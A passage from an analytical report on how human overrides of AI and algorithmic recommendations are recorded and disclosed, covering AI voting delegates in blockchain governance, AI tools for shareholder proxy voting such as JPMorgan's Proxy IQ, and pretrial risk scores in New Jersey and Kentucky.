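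His application had proposed storing the files on IPFS, a storage network that derives each file's address from its hash, so a link can never lead to a different version. He later chose ordinary file storage, partly because IPFS had its own difficulties. The choice was reasonable for a project that took one person 10 to 15 hours to build, but it replaced permanent links with links that depended on a script he had not yet written.

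Cybergov's *AGI achieved on-chain* was a dummy proposal on Paseo, a Polkadot test network. Its text was little more than a note that the developer was trying things out. A comment reporting three abstentions on the proposal appears many times on a test website, under an unrelated discussion, *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. Every copy links to the same files and to a general page for the GitHub runs, not to a particular run, so a reader cannot tell from the comments whether the models voted many times or the program posted one result repeatedly. These were trials, so they are not evidence of vote-shopping, but the same ambiguity would be hard to resolve on a real referendum.

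It is unclear whether Karim ever held a re-vote on a real referendum or cast a vote by hand. Neither his application nor his write-up describes either, but this is weak evidence that he didn't, because the Polkadot Forum lists the last activity in the two threads as 6 and 10 September 2025, when the system had only just begun to vote. Settling the question would mean going through the issue tracker and comparing each vote on the blockchain with its manifest, which the design allows but does not require.

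The delegation did not last long. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* dates the fifth group, which had 12 delegates, from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026. There has been no sixth group so far, and Blockchain News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* quotes the foundation as saying that the fifth would be "the last for now". The closure also affected human delegates, so it was not a judgment on Cybergov. Karim had said he would consider the project a success if even one person other than the foundation delegated votes to it.

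### Referendums 1754 and 1755

Two weeks after the fifth group started, an Australian-style company named Clawbird put forward two referendums on how AI delegates should behave.

Luke Schoen, a researcher at Clawbird Pty Ltd, had first posted a draft, *Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol for Algorithmic Delegates*, for discussion. Schoen asked for feedback on its scope and possible edge cases, and nobody commented.

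Referendum 1754, the *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol*, dealt mainly with votes in which an AI delegate has a stake. Such a delegate was to consider standing aside when a proposal concerned the oversight of AI delegates, its own funding or the source of its voting power. When a person and an AI system decided together, the delegate would have had to quantify each one's contribution and publish the figures.

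Referendum 1755, the *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*, would have required a history of human interventions. It would also have required delegates to document changes in how they made decisions, which would cover edits to a prompt. The argument was that a delegate should name whoever or whatever actually makes the decision, just as a contractor in public procurement has to name its subcontractors.

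Voters rejected referendum 1754, while 1755 timed out, which on Polkadot normally means that a referendum never reached the stage at which voters decide it. Le Nexus, a group that votes on Polkadot referendums, commented that it opposed 1754 because Cybergov had already set good standards for AI voting, in its view, and Polkadot did not need "that level of bureaucracy". On 1755, it wrote that it did not understand the proposal's value, that the text was hard to read, and that Clawbird should have explained how the two proposals differed.

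The complaint about bureaucracy seems fair for the numerical shares. If an operator reads the models' result, hesitates and lets it stand, the human contribution is hard to quantify, and any figure would be falsely precise. A note that the operator changed the vote from Nay to Aye would be easier to write and more informative.

The complaint is less convincing against a list of interventions, because an operator who rarely or never intervenes would have little or nothing to write. Le Nexus was right that Cybergov published a great deal without any rule requiring it, but that was Karim's choice, and the next operator might not do the same. Cybergov's standards also did not include a list of interventions. The term "intervention" would have needed a definition, though, because 1755 did not say whether it covered granting a re-vote or rewording a prompt.

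The clause on past interventions appeared among many other duties in the referendum that timed out, and the objection about bureaucracy concerned the other referendum. The two results therefore don't amount to a decision against disclosing overrides.

### Event Horizon

On Arbitrum, another blockchain governed by its token holders' votes, the dispute was about AI systems replacing people. Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that a project named Event Horizon received a grant and a one-year delegation of votes to bring more human voters into Arbitrum's decisions. The project's target was 2,625 participants, but about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal, roughly half a percent of the target.

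The team then switched to autonomous AI agents, which cast some 80 to 90 votes per proposal. The number of votes had risen several times over, but the project was no closer to its original purpose. According to Shreves, the community had not authorised the change. Somebody formally challenged it, and the community did not renew the delegation when it expired around September 2025. Shreves cites a May 2025 forum thread whose title refers to "ratifying" the switch to agents, which suggests that the question of approval came up only once the change was under way.

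Shreves concludes that the community objected more to the process than to the use of AI itself. This is one outside observer's account, and other explanations for the lapse are possible, since several similar projects lost their funding in the same months. Still, the case shows why a voting record needs to show who or what cast each vote. A total of 85 votes looks like a success if readers assume people cast them. A rule that covers only human overrides of AI would have missed the team's change in who was deciding, because nobody overrode a recommendation.

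The same wave of closures affected Polkassembly, a website that carried both Cybergov's rationales and the debate about 1754. It became a read-only archive after voters declined to fund it further. The hashes on the blockchain do not depend on any such site, but if the files they refer to disappear, no one can use the hashes to find out what a model recommended or what a person did about it.

### Monolith

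Monolith, an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, keeps human and machine votes separate from the start. According to the lab's *How the Human Window Works*, several AI models first vote on a question, and the site displays their result. People with an invitation code can then split their vote among the options or give up to 95% of it to the models. When voting closes, the models receive the number of human participants and may transfer some of their own voting weight to the humans as a group. The final page shows the winner on machine votes alone, the winner after everyone has voted, and the share of the total that came from people.

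Readers can immediately see whether human participation changed the outcome. It is harder to tell what caused the change, because part of it may come from models that passed weight to the human side at the end, so the site also publishes a table of who gave how much weight to whom. For one round recorded by MIT Media Lab, the site lists eight answers from each of two models, all for the same option. Publishing every answer is a simple protection against selective reruns, at least for the runs that the site itself carries out.

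Monolith does not record overrides in the strict sense, because nobody has to approve the machine result and a person who disagrees only adds weight to another option. In early September 2026, MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* showed 16 completed rounds and one human participant, and models had written some of the questions. The site is useful as a design, but with almost no human use, it offers no evidence on how people behave when they see such a display.

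Showing the machine's recommendation first creates a clear baseline, but it also lets voters see the advice before they have formed a view, and research on automation bias suggests that some will follow it too readily. The organisation could instead publish only a hash of the recommendation before the vote and release the recommendation itself afterwards. Voters would then decide without seeing it, and nobody could alter it to match the outcome. This would suit a board that wants an independent comparison with its own judgement, but not an official who needs the advice to decide.

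## Shareholder votes prepared with AI

Investment funds vote on thousands of company decisions a year, often with a recommendation from someone else, and American funds must publish how they voted. They were publishing these records long before anyone used language models to prepare votes, so the records are a useful guide to what a rule on AI recommendations might achieve. In January 2026, news emerged that JPMorgan, one of the largest fund managers, was moving its American votes to its own AI tool.

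### How a recommendation becomes the default

A company's shareholders vote, usually once a year, on who should sit on the board, how much executives should earn, and any proposals from shareholders. Few attend the meeting. The rest vote by proxy, sending instructions for somebody else to cast their votes. When savers hold shares through a fund, the fund's manager normally votes on their behalf. The manager is a fiduciary, legally bound to act in the clients' interest.

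The volume of shareholder votes is hard to handle. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in 2025, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Its stewardship team, which handles voting and talks to companies, had 31 members at the end of that year. That is more than 3,200 proposals per member, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work. A survey by Glass Lewis (2026) found that stewardship teams most often have fewer than five members.

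Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) are the two main proxy advisers. They read companies' filings, recommend a vote on each item, and can also handle the voting process. The Fortune commentary *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that they were influential because following their advice, though no rule required it, saved investors effort and was easy to defend afterwards.

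In his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, given on 8 January 2026, Brian Daly said that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendation as their default voting instruction. Daly directs the Division of Investment Management at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but was giving his own views. Managers can override the default, he said, but everybody knows how much effort that takes. He partly blamed the SEC, whose past actions may have led managers to regard the advisers' services as legally safe.

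With this kind of default, a vote can go out even if nobody at the fund looks at the item. A vote that matches the recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of human judgement than a click on an "approve" button, which at least shows that a person was present.

Daly also asked whether clients should be concerned when a manager's votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to a proxy adviser's standard positions. Outsiders can look for this pattern because the big advisers publish their standard policies and apply them for many clients. But Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* points out that large investors often tailor or override the advisers' recommendations.

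### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

On 7 January 2026, the day before Daly's speech, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm had stopped using proxy advisers for US votes. The internal memo behind the story, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, describes the replacement, Proxy IQ, as an AI-powered tool that aggregates and analyses proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. JPMorgan had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, it was now giving up their vote-management services too.

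It is less clear whether Proxy IQ recommends votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's report that Proxy IQ will give recommendations to portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own account of the project lists other uses of AI, namely assessing filings, aggregating data and summarising research.

There is an override to record only if Proxy IQ makes a recommendation and the manager votes differently, for example "for" when it recommends "against". If it only summarises, the summary can still influence the vote. A summary of a pay plan that begins with a fall in the share price will probably produce more votes against the plan than one that begins with the targets the executives met. A log of overrides would not show this influence, so an outsider would need to see the summary.

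There also appears to be no public information on which language model Proxy IQ uses, how often it makes mistakes, or how often portfolio managers disagree with it.

JPMorgan's later documents describe a more limited change than the memo, which claims that the firm has fully eliminated "any reliance on external proxy advisors" for its US voting. The firm's report makes exceptions for conflicts of interest and for cases where rules require an outside party to vote. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), outside voting services still administer the voting instructions for all companies, and one group of index strategies delegates all its votes to such a service. A published JPMorgan vote could therefore reflect a portfolio manager's judgement, a fixed house rule or an outside service's decision, and AI may have contributed to only some of these votes.

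### What JPMorgan counts as an override

JPMorgan's guidelines define the term "Override", but for a different purpose. Some guidelines fix in advance how the firm will vote on a certain kind of proposal, and an Override is a vote against one of these. A staff member called the proxy administrator then reviews the considerations and recommendations of the investment or stewardship staff, refers the case to a committee if necessary, and keeps the required records. Depending on the region, these records include a statement that the vote was free of material conflicts of interest and inside information.

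The chapter on the voting process does not mention AI, and an Override in JPMorgan's sense and an override of an AI recommendation can each happen without the other. Suppose a house rule requires a vote against a certain director, but Proxy IQ misreads the filing and recommends "for". A manager who spots the mistake and votes "against" has overridden the AI but followed the rule, so there is no Override to document. A manager who accepts the recommendation unknowingly breaks the rule, and nobody will document that either unless somebody notices.

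JPMorgan decides many of the most disputed votes case by case, including those on executive pay, environmental and social proposals, mergers and contested board elections, so there is no fixed rule to override. Busy managers are also most likely to need a summary of a long filing for these votes. The proxy administrator keeps records of significant decisions, but the guidelines do not require comparing those decisions with what an AI recommended.

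JPMorgan is more explicit about disagreement between colleagues. Each portfolio team may vote its clients' shares as it sees fit, but a team that votes differently from other teams must document its reasons. In 2025, teams or accounts split on 2,198 proposals, about 2.2% of the total. In later years, this count could give a rough indication of how often teams depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations. If Proxy IQ gives every team the same recommendation, at least one side of every split on a US proposal must have departed from it. However, some splits may arise because an outside service voted part of the shares, and the count misses cases where all teams reject a recommendation.

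All this documentation stays in an internal log. The guidelines require JPMorgan to keep any document its "personnel" created that was material to a voting decision. It is doubtful whether that wording covers a summary written by software, although the list of records to keep may not be exhaustive. If the firm does not keep the summaries, even its own auditors could not reconstruct what a manager saw before voting.

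### What Form N-PX discloses

A rule the SEC adopted in 2003 requires funds to file Form N-PX, a yearly record of how they voted, and make that record available to their shareholders. Amendments adopted in 2022 require funds to describe each item in the words of the company's ballot and assign it to categories such as director elections or the environment. Funds also have to report how many shares they voted and in which direction, according to the SEC's *Enhanced Reporting of Proxy Votes*.

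Gabelli 787 Fund's *Form N-PX Proxy Voting Record* (2025) has 15 columns, most of which identify the company, the meeting, the item and the fund. The "vote source" column records whether the company or a shareholder put the item on the ballot, not who recommended the vote. Another column gives the fund's vote and whether it was for or against management. The last column, "other info", has room for a note.

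Form N-PX thus already shows whether each vote followed the recommendation of the company's management. It has no column for the recommendation of a proxy adviser or an AI system, for who or what produced that recommendation, or for the fund's reason. The SEC could add the same comparison for the fund's own proxy adviser or AI tool without redesigning the form. Defining what counts as a recommendation would be harder, as the uncertainty about Proxy IQ illustrates.

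The form covers the twelve months to the end of June, so JPMorgan's filings for the 2026 season combine votes from before and after the switch to Proxy IQ. The form doesn't require the firm to mark the change or mention AI, though the firm could add a note under "other info". Any difference between the votes before and after January would be hard to attribute to the tool because the ballots change as well. The Daily Upside, for example, cites a fall in environmental proposals from 173 in 2024 to 133 in 2025.

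### The Kentucky voting report

The Teachers' Retirement System of Kentucky, a public pension fund, publishes more than Form N-PX requires of investment funds. Its *Proxy Voting Report* for the last quarter of 2025 lists the fund's vote on each item, the recommendation of the company's management, and an adviser's recommendation. All three are the same in most cases, but some differ.

| Meeting | Item | System's vote | Management | Adviser |
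|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 9 December | Elect every director annually | For | Against | Against |
| Thor Industries, 17 December | Approve executive pay | Against | For | For |
| Viatris, 5 December | Elect six of the 13 directors | Against | For | For |
| Cisco, 16 December | Report on the financial value of inclusion programmes | Against | Against | Against |

The Palo Alto Networks line concerns a shareholder proposal to hold a vote on every director every year. The cybersecurity company divides its directors into classes, and shareholders at the December meeting could vote only on the three in "Class II". Annual votes on all directors would make it easier to replace the whole board at once. Management and the adviser both recommended voting against the proposal, but the retirement system voted for it.

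A fund that cast the same vote would report on Form N-PX that it voted "for" and that this went against management's recommendation. The Kentucky report also shows that the system did not follow its adviser's recommendation.

The report gives no reason, so it is hard to tell whether anybody made an individual judgement. The system may have a standing policy in favour of annual elections, in which case a general rule produced the vote and perhaps nobody considered the circumstances of Palo Alto Networks. The Viatris votes are also unexplained. The system opposed six directors there and supported seven, against advice to support them all. One sentence in the report could have explained whether it had a single objection, for example to a decision the six had taken together, or a separate objection to each.

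Readers would also benefit from knowing who the adviser is, since the column is headed only "Adviser Recommendation". At the Microsoft, Cisco, AutoZone, Thor, Viatris and Palo Alto Networks meetings, the adviser agreed with management on every item. It may have assessed each proposal and reached the same view, or it may follow management by default. A column for AI recommendations would have the same weakness if it did not identify the system and its instructions.

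Even so, the report shows that a public body can print recommendations next to its votes, line by line, with little explanation. A fund could add a column for an AI tool's recommendations in the same way. Publishing the tool's "for" or "against" after the meeting would reveal little about how the tool works, even if the tool is proprietary.

### What the vendors offer

Daly ended his speech with what he called a plug for AI. He imagined an agent that reads hundreds of company filings, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes at almost no cost. People would have to review its output, and managers would have to consider transparency and auditability. He did not define auditability, and under some definitions a manager could satisfy it with a log that only the firm and its regulator can see. He also did not return to his earlier point about defaults, which applies equally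 to defaults set by an AI system.

Proxywise AI, a start-up, sells a system with such a log. Its founders describe the system on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The software collects the evidence relevant to a fund's voting policy before it makes a recommendation, so an early conclusion does not influence which facts it selects. If the policy is ambiguous or the information is insufficient, the software marks the item for review and lists the points a person should consider.

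The log holds a rationale for confirmations as well as overrides, so it avoids requiring an explanation only when the user disagrees with the AI. But the founders do not make clear whether the user has to write the rationale for a confirmation. If the software stores its own argument next to the user's click, that argument will look like the user's reason.

A user can also save an override as a precedent for similar cases. This is useful, but it makes the override rate harder to interpret. Suppose the software recommends approving a pay plan, but the manager votes against it because the company paid bonuses despite missing its targets. The manager saves the decision as a precedent. The next year, the software follows that precedent and recommends voting against a similar plan, and the manager agrees. The log then contains an override for the first year and a confirmation for the second, although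 the same human judgement decided both votes. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the system has learned the manager's views or that the manager has stopped checking. Readers can tell which only if the log shows which recommendations are based on earlier overrides.

The founders estimate that about 90% of items are straightforward and the other 10% need judgement. An overall override rate hides this difference. A manager who overrides half of the hard recommendations and none of the easy ones has a rate of only 5%, which might look like rubber-stamping.

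Proxywise ran two pilots in the 2026 voting season, one with an asset owner and one with a large asset manager, alongside the institutions' existing procedures. The founders report that the recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than the institution had in its past votes. They treat this as a bias to correct, partly by adding overrides as precedents. That is reasonable if the past votes reflected what the institution wanted. If staff had just followed a proxy adviser's default for years, the correction would build that adviser's views into the new system. The founders' post does not give an override rate for either pilot, so it is better evidence of what the software can record than of how people use it.

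Two executives at Glass Lewis, which also sells AI services for proxy voting, dispute what other vendors mean by "human in the loop". In *AI and the Fiduciary Test*, Brutian and Beigi (2026) argue that the label covers very different arrangements. In the most common design, the software does everything from reading the filing to recommending a vote, and a person then looks for errors. They think this leaves only a record of approval. They want specialists to set the rules for what the AI may conclude and to step in at defined points during the analysis, which they say creates a record of judgement.

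Brutian and Beigi's concern about late review is consistent with the research on automation bias. Glass Lewis' *The Fiduciary Test for AI in Proxy Voting* adds that reviewers get tired during the voting season and tend to start agreeing with output that sounds plausible. Brutian and Beigi also propose a sensible test for any vendor, in which a client picks a difficult case, such as a contested board election, and asks when a person gets involved, what evidence that person checks, what happens if they disagree with the AI, and what documentation this produces.

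Their alternative is less convincing as a safeguard for the final vote. The specialists who write the rules work for Glass Lewis, but it is the fund manager who owes a duty to the fund's clients, and the manager can accept a carefully prepared recommendation without reading it. Writing rules in advance also does not involve judging a particular case. The UK regulator's draft guidance does not count system design as involvement in a decision for the same reason. Glass Lewis analysts do review important findings before the company's clients receive them, but a record of that review would show Glass Lewis's judgement rather than the fund's.

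Brutian and Beigi also overstate the SEC's position when they write that it has called for human accountability that goes beyond reviewing the output. They seem to be referring to Daly's speech, but he asked for trained systems, reviewed output and attention to some general principles, and he was not speaking for the Commission. Glass Lewis has a commercial reason to favor a strict standard, since it loses business when managers such as JPMorgan build their own tools.

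From 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its standard recommendation with one based on each client's own policy. This may well lead to more thoughtful votes, but it will make them harder to check from outside. At present, a researcher can estimate how often a fund departs from the standard recommendation by comparing it with the fund's votes. After the change, only Glass Lewis and the client will know the recommendation unless the client publishes it, as Kentucky does. Recommendations from an in-house tool like Proxy IQ are also hidden from outsiders unless the firm using it publishes them.

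### Rule changes in 2026

The changes under discussion in Washington mostly concern proxy advisers and shareholder proposals. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC's chairman to consider whether proxy advisers should register with the agency and disclose more about their recommendations, methods and conflicts of interest. Requiring this disclosure could help outsiders reconstruct what an adviser recommended. The requirement would probably not apply to an investment manager that builds a tool for its own votes, because it does not sell advice to other investors.

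In autumn 2026, PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Proxy Voting Rule Comment Period* listed an SEC proposal to end federal regulation of shareholder proposals under Rule 14a-8, which governs when a company must put one on its ballot. The change could affect how many contested items funds vote on, and therefore how many occasions they have to override an AI recommendation. Judging by its title, the proposal does not deal with what funds disclose about their decisions.

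Form N-PX seems likely to stay much as it is. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Proxy Voting Form Alive* (2026) summarises an April notice in which the SEC asked for comments on extending the form without big changes. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports that in July Daly again invited fund managers to discuss their voting practices with SEC staff. A manager that wants to disclose its overrides can already use the form's "other info" column, without waiting for a new rule.

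## Judges who depart from a risk score in New Jersey and Kentucky

Since January 2017, a New Jersey judge who releases an arrested person on terms other than those a risk assessment recommended has had to explain why in writing. Kentucky passed a related law in 2011. In both states, the judge's decision determines whether people who have not been convicted wait for trial at home or in jail.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

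A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or face a new charge if released before trial. New Jersey uses the Public Safety Assessment, which Laura and John Arnold's foundation developed with outside researchers. It is a simple statistical formula, not modern AI, and a person with a list of the weights could calculate it by hand. The New Jersey Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024 lists nine factors, including the person's age, any pending charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The formula produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity, and a flag for people at higher risk of violence. Court staff generated 54,633 assessments in 2024.

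A separate set of rules combines the scores with the current charges to produce a recommendation. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out these rules step by step. Scores of 4 on both scales lead to level 2 monitoring, with one phone call and one meeting a month. If a charge falls under the No Early Release Act, which covers the most serious offences, the recommendation rises to level 3, with a call or meeting every week. Certain weapons charges raise it by one more level, to home detention or electronic monitoring. A score of 6 on either scale normally leads to "no release recommended", and so do some charges regardless of the scores.

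The framework can therefore recommend against releasing a defendant with low scores. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) also dealt with a second defendant, Hassan Travis, who had no criminal record and scored 1, the lowest possible score, on both scales. Because prosecutors had charged him with first-degree robbery, the framework recommended against release. The judge followed the recommendation and detained him, but someone who saw only the two scores and the word "detained" would probably take this for a harsh override.

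Court staff also intervene before the judge sees anything. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, describe how they check a preliminary version of the assessment, add missing convictions from other states and correct mistakes, after which the software recalculates the scores. Staff then choose release conditions and draft an order for the judge, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Division Overview* (2018). A judge who agrees can adopt the draft.

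### What a New Jersey judge has to explain

Section 2A:162-23 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), requires a court to explain an order that is contrary to a risk assessment's recommendation on the method or conditions of release. The court "shall provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release".

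That document also tells defendants which conditions they must obey, so they can read why the judge departed from the recommendation. The provision does not address access for anyone else or require courts to collect or count the explanations. Anderson and colleagues report that the judge reads the scores and the recommendation into the court record at the first hearing. Someone in the courtroom could therefore notice an override, but would need the release order to see the written explanation.

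This explanation rule appears one-sided, because a judge who releases somebody on the recommended terms does not have to explain the decision. According to the Judiciary's overview, however, a judge who orders detention must always provide written findings and a statement of reasons, whatever the recommendation was.

| Recommendation | Judge's order | Written reasons required? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended terms | No |
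| Release | Release on different terms | Yes, because the order is contrary to the recommendation |
| No release | Release | Yes, for the same reason |
| Release | Detention | Yes, as for every detention |
| No release | Detention | Yes, as for every detention |

In New Jersey, agreeing with the framework saves a judge work only when the recommendation is to release. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain must still write reasons, which seems sensible when the decision takes away somebody's liberty.

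It is less clear what counts as contrary to a recommendation. The statute refers to a recommendation made in a risk assessment, which covers release and the level of monitoring. The overview describes the complete recommendation as the staff's draft order, which includes specific conditions. If a judge keeps the recommended level but removes the draft's curfew, an explanation would be due under the overview's description but not under the statute's.

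Some overrides add information that the formula leaves out. New Jersey's risk scores exclude juvenile records, and in 2017 the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, had to consider how much weight a defendant's juvenile record should have. If a judge detains someone partly because of such a record, it would be odd to count that as evidence that the formula works badly or that the judge distrusts it. Only the judge's explanation shows whether an override adds information or disputes the formula.

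### How the courts enforced the duty

The New Jersey Supreme Court applied the rule in *State v. Baker* (2017), five months after the rule took effect. A trial judge had released a defendant against a recommendation to detain and had given no written explanation. The State appealed, and on 1 June the justices sent the case back for the judge to write an explanation.

They required the judge only to supply the missing reasons, not to reconsider the release. Those reasons would come at least seven weeks after the decision, and an explanation written that late may be a reconstruction, even if the judge is sincere. Pilots in the cockpit experiments remembered cues that had never appeared.

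The case also shows that enforcing the rule falls mainly to prosecutors, who have a strong motive to appeal when a judge releases somebody against the recommendation. A defendant released with slightly closer monitoring than the framework recommended has much less reason to complain about a missing explanation. Judges therefore probably explain lenient overrides more reliably than strict ones, though there seem to be no figures on either.

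In the Mercedes case the trial judge did give reasons, though they were of mixed quality. Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting in Camden and over 349 bags of heroin police found in a car. The framework recommended against release in both cases, but the judge released him on level 3 monitoring. The judge thought the identification in the shooting case was weak. In the drug case, he noted that the high scores, 5 and 6, depended heavily on one factor, which treated the shooting as a "pending charge" although police had not yet arrested Mercedes for it. Without that factor, he said, the framework would have recommended release.

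The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the judge that the assessment was wrong about the pending charge, but it disagreed with other parts of his reasoning. He had treated two drug convictions as one because the sentences came on the same day, he appeared to have given little weight to nine missed court dates, and he should not have discounted the drug evidence over doubts about an informant. The justices could not tell how much each point had affected the result, so they returned the case to him. Mercedes's release remained on hold.

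A log of overrides would have two entries for this hearing, and a reader could not have told from them that one rested partly on a real mistake in the data. The judge's explanation let a higher court keep the good reason and question the others. If he had followed the recommendation, he would have had to write reasons for detention, but he could have cited the high scores among them, and the error might well have gone unnoticed.

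The same judgment limited the reasons a judge may give for following a recommendation to detain. Under the original court rule, a recommendation against release could be sufficient evidence for detention. The justices revised the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. They also let people already in jail ask for a new hearing if their detention order had relied solely on such a recommendation. This remedy works only if orders state what the judge relied on, even when the judge followed the framework's recommendation.

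### How often New Jersey judges override

New Jersey does not appear to publish the share of recommendations that its judges override. The available figures, which could be mistaken for an override rate, cover prosecutors' requests for detention. According to the Mercedes judgment, prosecutors made 19,366 such requests in 2017. Of the 14,016 that reached a hearing, judges granted 57.4% and denied the rest.

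A judge who denies a prosecutor's request for detention disagrees with the prosecutor, but not necessarily with the framework. If the framework recommended release, the judge followed it.

A New Jersey judge also cannot detain anybody unless the prosecutor asks. That year the police or courts issued warrants against 44,319 defendants, and prosecutors made no request in roughly 25,000 of those cases. If the framework recommended "no release" for one of these defendants, the judge had to release them anyway. A simple comparison of recommendations with outcomes would count that release as a judicial override, even though the prosecutor made the choice.

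The rules behind the recommendation also change. The 2024 framework automatically recommends against release when a defendant is charged with both a firearms offence and certain other offences, such as aggravated assault or burglary. The Supreme Court's 2018 description of the framework includes no such step. Adding a rule like this could raise the override rate even if no judge became more lenient.

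All of these problems can be solved. The court administration gave Anderson and colleagues the scores, recommendations and initial release conditions for each warrant case in 2017. Someone with the same data and a list of the prosecutors' requests could calculate a fair rate for each kind of recommendation.

A high override rate can be evidence of arbitrary decisions rather than careful independent review. *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, recounts a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. These overrides were part of the case against the judges in a lawsuit over the county's cash-bail system, which the courts held unconstitutional because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

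### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required a risk assessment in bail decisions. It made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. Judges had to give a reason only if they departed from that default by requiring money bail.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by Megan Stevenson, examines more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the law. Stevenson complains that earlier research had mostly estimated what should happen if courts used risk assessment tools, and had largely ignored what judges do with them. Judges changed the kind of bail they set considerably, but the share of people released from jail rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have managed to pay before. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed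 court dates and new offences before trial also increased with the additional releases.

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the original gain had been lost by 2016. It also mentions later legal changes that gave judges more leeway, so habit may not be the whole explanation. The article says nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments, and a researcher at a Kentucky policy institute said judges often disregarded them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compare Kentucky with Virginia, argue that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

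The duty to give a reason evidently did not hold judges to the default, perhaps because a judge who sets bail many times a day will soon have a standard phrase, such as "flight risk." The Intercept (2020) reports that police in Hardin County arrested Demontez Campbell at the house where he lived, and that the authorities considered him a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away. Flight risk is a legitimate ground for refusing release, but a reader who finds only those two words in a file cannot tell whether they refer to a history of missed court dates or to a home town.

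Kentucky later took some minor cases out of this process through its Administrative Release programme, which let eligible low-level arrestees go without an individual bail decision by a judge. Albright (2025) finds that their rate of release without money bail rose by 50 percentage points, more than tripling. This estimate assumes that, without the programme, eligible and ineligible defendants would have followed parallel trends. The comparison with the 2011 law is rough, because many of the cases under that law were harder. Still, the default that took effect without a judge changed release rates far more than the one that judges could override by giving a reason.

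In research released in 2019, the economist Alex Albright studied the 2011 law by comparing Black and white defendants with similar risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the recommended release for Black defendants in the moderate category than for comparable white defendants. According to the Criminal Legal News article, judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

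Stevenson found no effect of the law on racial disparities once she allowed for different trends across regions. Her result concerns who stayed in jail and Albright's concerns the first bail decision, so they do not contradict each other. Albright's finding matters more for designing a record, because even written reasons could hide the difference if the judge wrote "moderate risk" in one file and nothing in the other.

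### Recommendations and blame

Judges may follow a recommendation because it tells them something about the defendant, or because following it protects the judges themselves. Kentucky's reform offers a way to separate these reasons, because between 2011 and 2013 the recommendations judges received changed while the predictions stayed the same. The recommendations affected bail decisions independently of the predictions.

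Albright's explanation is that an official recommendation can protect judges from blame. If a judge acting alone releases a man who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is the judge's. A judge who followed an official recommendation to release him can point to it, which makes a lenient decision less risky for the judge's career.

Something like this shift of blame from judges to the formula occurred in New Jersey. In April 2017, the New Jersey Attorney General passed on complaints from police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify the assessment and the framework. Law enforcement wanted fleeing from the police and certain firearms offences to count as violent.

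Publishing whether judges followed or overrode a recommendation would probably push them towards following it, because the record would shield them from blame only if they had followed it. If the tool mostly recommends release, the result may be fewer people in jail. A stricter tool would lead to more people in jail, and judges who had good grounds to release someone would take a greater personal risk by doing so.

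### Why an override often cannot be marked right or wrong

Overrides in bail cases are hard to evaluate by their results, because when a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. The outcome, or "label", exists only for the people judges selected for release.

According to the New Jersey Judiciary's report, 10.9% of 2023 defendants released with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge during the follow-up period, compared with 66.2% of those released with the highest score, a 6. The score clearly distinguishes between groups, but about a third of the highest-risk group faced no new charge. A judge who detains somebody with a 6 will never find out whether that person would have faced one if released. In Kentucky, 76% of released people in a higher-risk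 group had no new charge before trial in 2018, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*.

These percentages describe only people who were free. Those in jail with the same score may have been more dangerous, which could be why a judge kept them there.

Suppose the framework recommends against release for 100 people. The judge overrides it for 40 of them, and 10 of the 40 are later charged with a new crime. If the judge had released everybody, the number charged could have been as low as 10, if none of the 60 detained people would have offended, or as high as 70, if all of them would have. In general,

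P(released and charged) ≤ P(charged if everyone were released) ≤ P(released and charged) + P(detained).

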